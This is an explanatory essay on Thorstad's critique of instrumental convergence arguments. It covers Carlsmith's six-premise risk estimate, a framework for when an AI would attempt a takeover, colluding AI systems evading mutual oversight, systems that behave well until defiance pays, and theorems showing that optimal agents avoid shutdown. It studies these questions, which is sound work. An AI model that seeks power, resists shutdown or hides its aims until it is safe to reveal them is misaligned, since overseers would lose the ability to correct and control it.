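# David Thorstad's critique of instrumental convergence and power-seeking arguments

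## Carlsmith's six premises and Thorstad's estimate of each

Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often begin by arguing that an AI system with almost any goal, from curing a disease to running a company, could reach that goal more easily with more money, more computers and fewer people able to switch it off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will still find the same means useful and so are likely to pursue them. If this holds for systems much more capable than people, some of them may seek power over humanity and get it.

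David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks nobody has yet made a good enough case for the fear that power-seeking AI will cause a catastrophe. He argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not support a claim strong enough to predict one. He criticises the version of the argument that Joe Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk.

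Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, using a model of the world. And the model is good enough to show them what they would gain from having power over people. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware, and makes six claims about the years up to 2070:

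1. Possibility: it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment Difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Power-Seeking: some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
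5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity, such as extinction or possibly permanent subjection. A system is misaligned if it has goals or behaviour that people did not intend or would not want. The premise names are Thorstad's. In the published table of reviewers' answers, Possibility is labelled "Timelines" and Power-Seeking is labelled "High-Impact Failures".

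Thorstad identifies two claims that people defend using instrumental convergence. Defenders of Power-Seeking appeal to it directly, arguing that power is valuable to agents with many different goals. Defenders of Alignment Difficulty use it to argue that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would be worthless.

### From six premises to 5%

Each premise is conditional on the ones before it. For Incentives, the question is how likely strong incentives are in a world where APS systems have become feasible. For Disempowerment, it is how likely humanity is to lose control for good in a world where misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The probability that all six hold is then a product:

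P(1 to 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

where the bar means "given". The premises need not be independent for this to work. But whoever fills in the later numbers has to imagine, in earnest, that the earlier premises came true.

Carlsmith put Possibility at 65%, relying on forecasts of AI progress that he did not defend in the report. He put Incentives at 80% because he expected planning and strategic awareness to help with many of the tasks people want done. Most of the other 20% covers a future in which collections of specialised systems do that work instead. He put Alignment Difficulty at 40% and found it hard to think about. He thought full alignment would be very hard because developers pick systems that score well on measured behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. But he also thought that a system only has to behave well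 in the situations it meets, that testing should expose many problems, and that companies have reasons not to release systems they doubt.

Thorstad gave Power-Seeking 65%, reasoning that if misaligned systems are tempting to deploy, some less careful developer will probably deploy them, though earlier accidents may have taught people to be more careful. He gave Disempowerment 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of ending human control. He gave Catastrophe 95% but said he had not thought about it very much.

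The product of Carlsmith's six estimates is about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that fit the general story but don't satisfy one of the premises. When he used his low-end estimate for every premise, the result was about 1%, and when he used his high-end estimates, it was about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

### Where Thorstad's number comes from

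Twelve reviewers of the draft let Open Philanthropy publish their answers, and Thorstad was one. They filled in a form, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which asked for rough subjective probabilities on loosely worded claims. Nobody should read the second significant figure of anything that follows. Thorstad's answers, beside Carlsmith's, were these:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Thorstad | Product so far | Carlsmith's figure ÷ Thorstad's |
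|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% | 75% | 75% | 0.9 |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 20% | 15% | 4 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 21% | 0.1% | 0.015% | 400 |
| Power-Seeking | 65% | 14% | 30% | 0.0045% | 2.2 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.00002% | 80 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 98% | 0.00002% | 1.0 |

Thorstad's total is about one in 4.5 million, and Carlsmith's is some 233,000 times as large. Most of that difference comes from Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, which together account for a factor of 32,000 (400 times 80). If Thorstad had accepted Carlsmith's figures for those two premises and kept his other estimates, his total would have been about 0.7%. The Possibility premise matters little to the dispute. Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems will be feasible, and complete certainty would raise his total by only a third.

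Thorstad had only a few main objections. He wanted more clarity about what counts as agentic planning and how much strategic awareness a system must have. He also wanted a positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he doubted that disempowerment would be permanent.

The request for clarity probably matters most for the Incentives premise. If planning includes any use of a model to choose an action, demand for it seems almost certain. If it means open-ended strategy about the whole human world, businesses may do well without it, and an estimate of 20% seems less strange.

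Thorstad's objection that Carlsmith gives no good argument for instrumental convergence bears on Alignment Difficulty, but it supports Thorstad's estimate less well here. If Carlsmith gave no good reason to think that most objectives lead to dangerous power-seeking, a reader has no reason to go as high as his 40%, but would need a further reason to be 99.9% sure that the premise is false. Thorstad could answer that dramatic, specific claims about the future should start with a very low probability, and Carlsmith himself felt that his story was "a very specific way things could go". That is a fair reason for a low estimate, though it does not obviously justify one in a thousand.

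Carlsmith has since partly agreed with Thorstad. In a later online exchange, he called the treatment of instrumental convergence one of the weakest parts of his report. Citing his earlier response to Thorstad, he agreed that the case for dangerous behaviour needs a fuller analysis of how hard it is to control a system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances. In later work, Thorstad extended the objection by distinguishing power that would be useful to a system from power the system is likely to pursue.

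Carlsmith himself gives several reasons to doubt Disempowerment. A system that seeks power may fail to get it. A misaligned system may need secrecy, but also computing power, money and factories, which leave traces. A system that beats the best individual workers might still lose to the best human organisations, especially if they have well-behaved AI helping them. Societies also react to disasters, as when nuclear accidents turned several countries against nuclear power. But Carlsmith worried that capabilities might rise too fast for such reactions, that careful developers would fall behind careless ones, and that some misaligned systems would behave well for years until open defiance was to their advantage.

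Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of AI catastrophe, argued the pessimistic side in another review, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He doubted that many systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone. He also expected people to waste any warning they got. He pointed out that Covid-19 was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, yet he would bet against a worldwide ban on the riskiest virus research. Carlsmith replied that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller accidents, did change what governments allowed. But he was sympathetic to Soares's first point and had been thinking about revising his figure for Disempowerment to reflect it.

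Someone who gives more weight to the nuclear example than to the pandemic could reasonably estimate well below 40%. Thorstad's 0.5% means expecting humanity to recover in 199 out of 200 such worlds, where by assumption people have already failed to learn enough from smaller accidents.

### The other reviewers

Soares put the overall risk above 77%, Daniel Kokotajlo at 65%, Eli Lifland at 30%, Ben Levinstein at 12%, Neel Nanda at 9%, Christian Tarsney at 3.5%, and David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer at 2% each. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), answering the same *Alignment report reviewer questions*, put it at 0.5%, and Ben Garfinkel put it at 0.4%. An anonymous computer scientist put it below 0.001%, possibly after misreading one premise. Levinstein, Tarsney and Wallace are philosophers, as Thorstad is, so philosophical training does not explain his position.

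Garfinkel's estimates are the most useful to compare with Thorstad's. Like Thorstad, he wanted more clarity about planning, doubted instrumental convergence as Carlsmith stated it, and thought that developers might find it easy to select for systems that do not seek power. Yet his overall probability is about 18,000 times Thorstad's. He gave Alignment Difficulty 15%, the lowest figure from anyone except Thorstad. The highest was Soares's 95%, for a very similar claim.

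That spread makes 0.1% hard to defend. If Thorstad thought there was even a 1% chance that Garfinkel's 15% was right, that would add 0.15%, more than his whole estimate. So he has to think there is less than a 1% chance that Garfinkel, the most sceptical of the other reviewers, is right. He can reply that Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, and that people who spend time on AI risk tend to be worried about it already. Carlsmith said the same of his own friends and colleagues, and thought it had probably influenced his judgment. This selection is a reason to discount the other reviewers' estimates, perhaps heavily, but a discount of more than 99% seems too much for someone as sceptical as Garfinkel.

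### Does multiplying six steps bias the answer?

Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland all had doubts about the method. Soares argued that people want to look reasonably unsure, so their estimates for each step drift towards 50%. At 50% per step, six steps multiply to about 1.5% and three steps to 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares noticed the effect in his own estimates, which gave a 77% chance of catastrophe for a three-step version of the argument and 69% for all six steps.

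He also objected to treating catastrophe, rather than survival, as the outcome that requires several conditions to hold. One could equally say that humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Giving these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% yields a 22.5% chance of survival.

Lifland's version of the worry was that readers of the six premises tend to ask whether some particular system will disempower humanity, when safety requires that no one anywhere deploy a system that does. Kokotajlo's six estimates multiply to about 44%, but he gave 65% overall, which shows how little he trusted the product.

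Carlsmith replied that some claims really do have many parts, and that multiplying probabilities is reasonable for them. One example is the claim that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He argued that condensing an argument into fewer steps can hide how many things must be true for its conclusion to hold. His own three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, again came to about 5%. He also doubted that survival strictly requires all three things on Soares's list.

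Whether or not this is a fair criticism of Carlsmith, the drift towards 50% cannot explain Thorstad's total, which is about 70,000 times smaller than the 1 in 64 that six estimates of 50% would give. The total is small because of two estimates, 0.1% and 0.5%, neither of which merely expresses uncertainty. Even if the other four premises were certain, these two would multiply to 1 in 200,000.

Soares also argued that if the first few surprising steps come true, a common cause is probably driving all of them, so the later steps should become much more likely. This does count against Thorstad, who gave Alignment Difficulty one chance in a thousand. If it turns out true anyway, and misaligned systems go on to do a trillion dollars of damage, his picture of AI will have gone badly wrong, and he should not be 99.5% confident about what happens next. But even with Power-Seeking, Disempowerment and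 Catastrophe all at 100%, his total rises only to 0.015%.

Catastrophes that don't satisfy all six premises could matter more. Carlsmith regarded his product as a lower bound because of them, though they added little to his estimate. They could account for nearly all of the risk on Thorstad's figures. Thorstad was 99.9% sure that Alignment Difficulty is false, but even if alignment is easy, someone could still botch it, a possibility Carlsmith raised with Soares. If the chance of that were only one in a hundred thousand, it would be about 45 times Thorstad's total. A commenter under Carlsmith's forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* made the related point that defining a risk more narrowly lowers the estimate, which may give readers false comfort. So 0.00002% is at best Thorstad's estimate for one path to catastrophe, and a poor guide to how safe he should think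 AI is.

### "Exaggerating the risks" and the case for longtermism

Some readers of the reviews found Thorstad's estimate funny. He has recalled that the top comment about it on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, was for a while from someone who had guffawed. He wrote about Carlsmith on his blog, *Reflective Altruism*, partly to explain why he still thought the risk was low.

He did so in a series called "Exaggerating the risks", where he argues overall that existential risks are substantially lower than many leading effective altruists believe. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) Thorstad knows these people well, having started the blog while working at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre close to the movement. *#18 David Thorstad*, an interview on the podcast Bio(un)ethical, still introduces him as an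 affiliate of the institute.

The series begins with climate change. Thorstad compared the estimate of climate risk in *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, with John Halstead's *Climate change and longtermism*, a book-length study of the same question. He chose climate because it is among the easiest of these risks to study empirically, and because he thought a widely quoted estimate was much too high. He then planned to move on to engineered pandemics and AI, which effective altruists emphasise more. By June 2023 he was finishing his discussion of Carlsmith in the eighth part.

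Climate estimates can be checked against physical models and a long record of measurements. Thorstad acknowledged that evidence about AI is harder to come by. He can therefore show that the reasons given for a high estimate are weak, but he has little evidence to establish a very low one.

A lower estimate of the risk matters to Thorstad because of longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority of our time. He writes that longtermists increasingly support this view by pointing to existential risks that could prevent future generations from being born, and that many of them name AI as the largest such risk this century. If the risk from AI is small, reducing it does little good, and work on poverty, global health and climate change looks better by comparison.

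Cutting the estimated risk by a factor of 233,000 cuts the expected benefit of removing it by the same factor, but that benefit could still be large if enough future lives are at stake. With a trillion lives at stake, a risk of one in 4.5 million would mean an expected loss of about 220,000 lives. A longtermist who accepts this kind of calculation could accept Thorstad's estimate and keep working on AI. The estimate would still change how that work compares with other ways of protecting the future, and how much the case for it depends on being willing to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes.

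In 2023, Britain convened an international summit with existential risk from AI on the agenda, and in 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at such risks. Thorstad thinks policy concern on this scale needs an equally strong argument, and that neither the argument from power-seeking nor the other main argument, that AI will improve itself at an explosive pace, is strong enough yet. But governments spend heavily on dangers far less likely than the ones most of the reviewers described. Even Garfinkel, who agreed with much of Thorstad's criticism, estimated a 1 in 250 chance, which would be alarming for the end of human control.

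## Why useful power need not be sought

Most discussions of instrumental convergence go back to a sentence in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He wrote that gaining certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He took this to imply that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Survival and resources are the standard examples.

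Thorstad breaks Bostrom's sentence into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that having certain things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Several later writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone and then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows. But an agent usually has several goals, and something that would help achieve one may hinder the rest.

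Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he cares more about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The assumption that he could get away with it matters because someone who refrained only for fear of prison would then rob the bank.

Even Goal Pursuit is too weak to support Carlsmith's last two premises, in which humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad pursues money in this sense when he hopes for his monthly salary, and an AI system that rented some extra computing time without permission would also meet the definition. He therefore adds a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue such things to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He observes that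 few people seek great power when doing so would seriously harm others, and hardly any seek control of the world. One reason is that they expect to fail, but most also find the prospect unappealing.

Carlsmith could object that his Power-Seeking premise is only that *some* deployed systems will seek power. If developers happened to build the few kinds of agent that want total control, it would not matter that most possible agents don't. That is true, but he would then need a reason to expect developers to build those kinds. Instrumental convergence was appealing because it seemed to let us predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals.

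### The charge against Carlsmith's report

Thorstad first made this objection on his blog, in the three parts of "Exaggerating the risks" that deal with Carlsmith. The last of these, Part 8, appeared on 3 June 2023. There he called Goal Realization "Likelihood of Goal Satisfaction" and thought it nearly trivial for sophisticated agents. Toddlers and toads could also achieve their goals more easily with more power and resources, but nobody concludes from this that a toad is disposed to disempower humanity. Carlsmith needed to argue that AI systems that would benefit from power, and know it, are likely to seek enough of it to disempower everyone. Thorstad complained that "so far we have literally not seen an argument for this claim".

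Carlsmith's central passage largely supports Thorstad's criticism. Carlsmith argues that "power is extremely useful to accomplishing objectives", which he thinks is true almost by definition, and that an agent with more options is more likely to have a good one among them. Both points support Goal Realization. To connect them to behaviour, he says that a system pursuing a problematic objective will generally have an incentive to gain power, "other things equal", and that a strategically aware planner can recognise the incentive and respond to it. But having such an incentive doesn't show that an agent will act on it, since Thorstad also has an incentive, other things equal, to rob the bank.

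Carlsmith's conclusion was also weaker than it may look. He argued that if a planning system misbehaves in pursuit of a problematic objective in some physically possible situation, one should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways in some physically possible situation. Such a system could still never meet a situation in which it would seek power, and a forecast of catastrophe depends on what systems do in the situations they actually meet.

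Elsewhere, though, Carlsmith did write about what agents would do. He described an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The agents learned to grab blocks and ramps and lock them in place, although the designers rewarded them only for hiding or for finding the hiders. This is evidence that agents seek useful resources, although these agents had a single aim and no moral constraints on pursuing it. Carlsmith also discussed incentives at some length. A person who hires a contractor pays him for his work and keeps him away from the company bank account, and Carlsmith thought people would need similar arrangements for AI.

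Carlsmith's best example on this point is that few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because the returns to the effort are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He concluded that people do seek power when it is easy to get. But picking up a cheque harms nobody. If the money were other people's and sat in a bank vault, many of those who would cross the street for a cheque would leave it there, as Thorstad would. Thorstad was therefore right that Carlsmith's report contains no good argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but it would be unfair to say that Carlsmith overlooked the drawbacks of seeking power.

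### Carlsmith's revised account

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith observed that high-level arguments for AI risk rarely examine the trade-offs facing an AI that is not yet all-powerful, and he called his own report "somewhat guilty in this respect". In a 2025 essay, he wrote that people often leave instrumental convergence amorphous and that he had left it "too amorphous" himself. He argued that one has to compare the AI's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative, not just find some part of its motivation that favours power.

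A commenter under the 2024 post credited Thorstad and others with making the point first, and suggested that Carlsmith had come to accept it. Carlsmith replied with passages from his report, including the one about the contractor, and the commenter withdrew the comment and apologised. Carlsmith did add Thorstad to a list of people who had objected on these grounds. He said that the criticism, along with other work on keeping AI under control, had made clearer to him the importance of what an AI stands to gain or lose.

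He explains his framework with an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, and who thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. Her *satisfaction* is how happy she is with keeping her job and not taking the money. Her *ambition* is how much she wants $10 million if having it means fleeing abroad and living under a false identity. Her *inhibition* is how much she minds lying and stealing to get it. Her *failure aversion* is how much she dreads the cases where the plan goes wrong, some of which end in arrest.

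Carlsmith gives no formula and does not assume that an AI strictly maximises expected value. But if it roughly does, his comparison comes to this. Let p be the chance of success, A the ambition, I the inhibition, F the failure aversion and S the satisfaction, all measured on one scale. Then theft, or a seizure of power, is worth attempting when

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the employee's satisfaction is 0, her ambition 10, her inhibition 4 and her failure aversion 8. With a 50% chance of success, the left side is 3 − 4 = −1, so she does not steal. She would steal if her chance of success rose above 57%. If her inhibition were 12, she would not steal even if she were certain to succeed, like Thorstad outside his bank.

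Goal Realization is a claim about A alone. In these terms, Thorstad's objection is that people have shown that A is large for many agents and then drawn a conclusion about the whole inequality. The other terms also give more options to developers, who can make theft harder, honest work more rewarding or the system more scrupulous, much as societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

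### When seizing power is easy

Carlsmith finds a good reply to Thorstad in the older literature, especially in Bostrom's work. Suppose an AI has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow world domination, and could take over very easily and in many different ways. Its chance of success is then close to 1, so failure aversion hardly matters. With so many routes, it can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. The inequality reduces to A > S, and the AI will seize power if it prefers the result even slightly to the best alternative.

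Bostrom imagined an AI told to make a single paperclip that takes over the world so it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. This is absurd as a picture of ambition, but it makes more sense if the AI loses nothing by taking over, since even a tiny gain in certainty would then be worth having. Someone who argues this way can accept everything Thorstad says about the difference between power being useful to an AI and the AI seeking it, and reply that an AI would seek useful power if it lost nothing by doing so.

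Removing the risk of failure is not enough to make an AI seek power, because Thorstad's bank robbery example already assumes there is no such risk. The reply therefore depends on the AI finding a way around its inhibitions. An AI could plausibly get around a narrow rule about methods. If it had a rule against lying, for example, it might find a way to mislead people that its own definition of lying doesn't cover. This is much less plausible for an AI that objects to the outcome. If a system cares whether people keep control of their future, every route to world domination leads to something it dislikes, however many routes there are. The strength of the reply then depends largely on whether AI systems would care about such things, as Thorstad does.

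Carlsmith himself has doubts, because whether a takeover is worth pursuing depends on what kind is available. Someone might like to be handed a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but not want one they could conquer only by reducing it to a nuclear wasteland. He also imagines a person who wants to make one paperclip and spend the coming week with family. If taking over the world meant a month away from home, that person could reasonably stay and be slightly less sure of making the paperclip. Defenders can always reply that the AI would be powerful enough to take the kingdom intact and still have the week with family, but each such reply assumes an even more powerful AI.

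A commenter under *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* also argued that a takeover can be easy without being rational. An AI might calculate that conquering the world would, on balance, leave it one paperclip worse off. The objection is sound, but it gets weaker as the AI gets stronger, since most of the drawbacks of a takeover come from opposition that a stronger AI could easily overcome.

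### Tarsney's results on near-absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar conclusion by proving theorems about agents whose goals are unknown. Tarsney is the reviewer who put the risk in Carlsmith's report at 3.5%. He reads Thorstad's case as mainly negative, showing that convergent power-seeking lacks support but not that it is false. He wanted to find out how much of the idea could be proved.

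Tarsney's agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy produces a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent has more power in a position from which it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, and it always chooses the position that contains the lottery with the highest expected utility. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utilities at random. He allows any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of preferences, and gives complete indifference a probability of zero.

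Suppose one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus some others. The position with more lotteries is never worse for the agent, and for some preferences it is strictly better because one of the extra lotteries is the best available. If the agent breaks ties at random, it will choose the position with more lotteries more than half the time.

The result is stronger when the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction. The agent can then improve on its favourite lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and the larger set will contain the new lottery. The agent will therefore choose the position with the larger set with probability 1. With some idealisation, survival meets the conditions for the weaker result, and usually for the stronger one, because a destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, which a surviving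 agent could also bring about by doing nothing.

These results are about what agents choose, so they go beyond Goal Realization. But they apply only when gaining power means giving nothing up, and Tarsney accepts that real choices are rarely if ever like that. He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what such agents are more likely to choose. Take ten possible outcomes and two positions:

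| Position | What the agent can do there | Value if nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | Value if one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Rule out one outcome and get an equal chance of each of the others | 1 | 1/9 |
| Boost | Raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each | 11/12 | 1/4 |

Agents that are easy to please prefer the veto, while those that are hard to please prefer the boost. Predicting which position a randomly chosen agent would prefer therefore requires knowing which kind is more common.

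This difficulty does not apply to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. An agent can do no better than guarantee its favourite outcome, so every expected-utility maximiser likes absolute power at least as much as any other position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts much more about agents with a good chance of gaining such power than about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and sacrifice a great deal for their ambitions. He adds that an agent might still decline to seek such power if its prospects were already very good or if the sacrifices required were very large.

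That gives the reply from decisive advantage some formal support, with two reservations. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and absolute power in his sense need not come at anyone's expense. In his example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested, so every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. This is likely enough between people and a misaligned AI, but Tarsney leaves the conditions under which it happens for future work.

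He also remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent AI would be more than enough reason to worry. This is a fair point, and it limits what Thorstad's objection can achieve. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a claim about what agents are *likely* to do, so someone could reject it, put the chance at one in twenty, and still be very worried.

### Would any AI have such an advantage?

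Thorstad's best answer to the reply comes from another paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. The singularity hypothesis is the idea that AI systems able to improve themselves will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. It is also the usual explanation for how one AI could get so far ahead of everyone else. Thorstad argues that its defenders have not justified the rapid growth it assumes. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, however fast the rest goes. Computing runs into physical limits, and large increases in computing power may bring only modest gains in intelligence.

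This is consistent with the 75% probability he gave Carlsmith's Possibility premise. An APS system needs to outperform the best humans only at some important tasks, which it could do without being able to defeat the rest of the world.

Even if AI systems did much of the research that produces better AI, progress would not have to become explosive. Suppose an advance that once took a year now takes six months. Progress would soon become explosive if the next equal advance took three months and the one after that six weeks, but it would be fast and steady if each continued to take six months. Thorstad doubts that the speed-ups would continue.

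A decisive advantage also depends on how far behind everyone else is. If research runs twice as fast, a six-month lead equals what used to be a year's progress, so faster research makes a given lead more dangerous even if rivals speed up equally. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast, but he doesn't think it's obvious. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist by then. Some would belong to rival developers, and others could help monitor the new system and secure the computers it runs on.

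Those other systems create a difficulty that *Against the singularity hypothesis* does not resolve. If people rely on many powerful AI systems to keep one another in check, the systems could take over by cooperating, even though none of them could do it alone. Carlsmith thinks this kind of vulnerability will be much harder to avoid than a single dominant AI. He also describes a case in which several systems break away independently, each taking some power, until people have none left. This could happen without any system wanting to rule the world, so it does not help much that most agents find world domination unappealing.

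Such stories need extra assumptions. The first needs a reason why systems with different goals would trust one another and prefer a share of the spoils to a continuing bargain with humanity. The second needs a reason why so many systems would go wrong before people could correct the first few. Copies of one model, or models trained in similar ways, might well have the same faults, which makes both stories easier to believe. Neither story depends on the explosive growth that Thorstad doubts, and his strongest objection to them is still the one he made about the bank.

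## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. Their power-seeking theorems are meant to show that agents with many different goals tend to seek power, keep their options open or avoid shutdown. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) examined two of the best-known theorems and concluded that neither strongly supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim about permanent disempowerment that Carlsmith's argument needs.

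### Stripping the regions an agent does not value

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published the older theorem in 2015. They imagine a universe made up of regions. A superintelligent agent moves resources between them for a fixed number of steps and tries to maximise the total value it places on their states. From some regions, it can get back at least as many resources as it puts in. If the agent is indifferent to such a region and could use the extra resources elsewhere, every optimal strategy involves taking them. If it cares about the region, it will still take them whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

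They illustrate this with a universe of bits, each of them usable (1), spent (0) or ruined (X). The agent gains a unit of energy by ruining a 1, and can use that unit to turn a 0 into a 1 anywhere else. Its score at each step is the number of 1s in each region times that region's weight, added up across regions. Suppose the region where humans live has a weight of 1 and another region has a weight of 3. Ruining a 1 in the human region lowers the agent's score by 1 per step, and using the energy to restore a bit in the other region raises it by 3, so the agent ruins every 1 in the human region.

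Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising. As an example, he says that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. His main reply is that Benson-Tilsen and Soares simply assume a low weight on the human region. The weights are set outside their model, presumably by the agent's designers, who could easily give the human region a high weight. If the weights were reversed, the same mathematics would imply that the agent plunders the rest of the universe for our benefit.

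Benson-Tilsen and Soares had a partial answer. Even an agent that puts a high weight on the human region turns many of the bits there into 1s and burns the rest, and people have complicated preferences that such a universe would probably not satisfy. A high weight therefore protects people only if it is placed on what they actually want. This is a serious worry, but as Thorstad points out, the theorems don't support it. They describe what an agent with the wrong values would do, and the dispute is about how likely the wrong values are.

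### Options, rewards and power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to avoid assumptions about what the agent values. Most later theorems build on this paper.

Their agent moves around a finite set of states. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent receives at every step it spends there. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. A patient agent, with γ close to 1, values distant rewards almost as much as those at the next step. The value of a plan is the sum of its discounted rewards, and V*(s, γ) is the value of the best plan starting from state s.

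Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They therefore average the value of the best plan over many possible reward functions:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions, weighted by how likely one thinks each is. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent is already there and can't change it. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

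Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down receives the same reward forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

Their main example starts with a choice between shutdown, a room on the left and a room on the right, with no way back from any of them. The right room has two states, and the agent can settle in either. The left room also has two, but the agent can settle in only one and must leave the other whenever it enters. So the right room offers a copy of everything in the left room and one more option.

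### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left. They define "most" by considering every way of relabelling a reward function's states, so that the same rewards go to different states. The theorem guarantees that, for any reward function, at least as many relabellings make right better than left as make left better than right. Someone unsure of the agent's rewards instead relabels their whole probability distribution over reward functions and compares how likely each act is to be optimal.

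The proof uses an involution, which swaps some pairs of states and leaves the rest alone. Here, it swaps each state in the left room with its counterpart on the right. Whenever left was better before the swap, right is better after it, because the right room now has the rewards that made left attractive. Repeating the swap restores the original rewards, so two different cases that favour left can't become the same case favouring right. Therefore, at least as many cases favour right as favour left.

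A slightly different theorem applies to shutdown, and it covers agents patient enough to care only about their long-run average reward. An impatient agent may prefer shutdown because it can get there in one step fewer. Thorstad applies the theorem about rooms to shutdown at every discount rate. Turner and colleagues' proof does not cover every discount rate for shutdown, but none of Thorstad's objections depends on this.

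Thorstad works through a case in his 2026 paper. He gives the eight states the values (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1), in the order shutdown, start, left entrance, the two left states, right entrance, the two right states. Swapping the values of shutdown and one of the right-hand states reverses the choice:

| | Shutdown | Left room | Right room | A patient agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 3 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | Shutdown |
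| After the swap | 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 | Right room |

After the swap, an agent with γ below 1/3 would still choose shutdown, since it would get the 1 a step sooner than the 3. For a fully patient agent, the only states that matter are those where it ends up. There are 1,680 distinct ways to arrange these eight numbers, and shutdown is strictly the best choice in 321 of them, or 19%.

In a follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli strengthened the guarantee by showing that, in a similar small environment, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the relabellings of any reward function. They added that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately, because the game has so many other possible outcomes.

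### The Dreamland Problem

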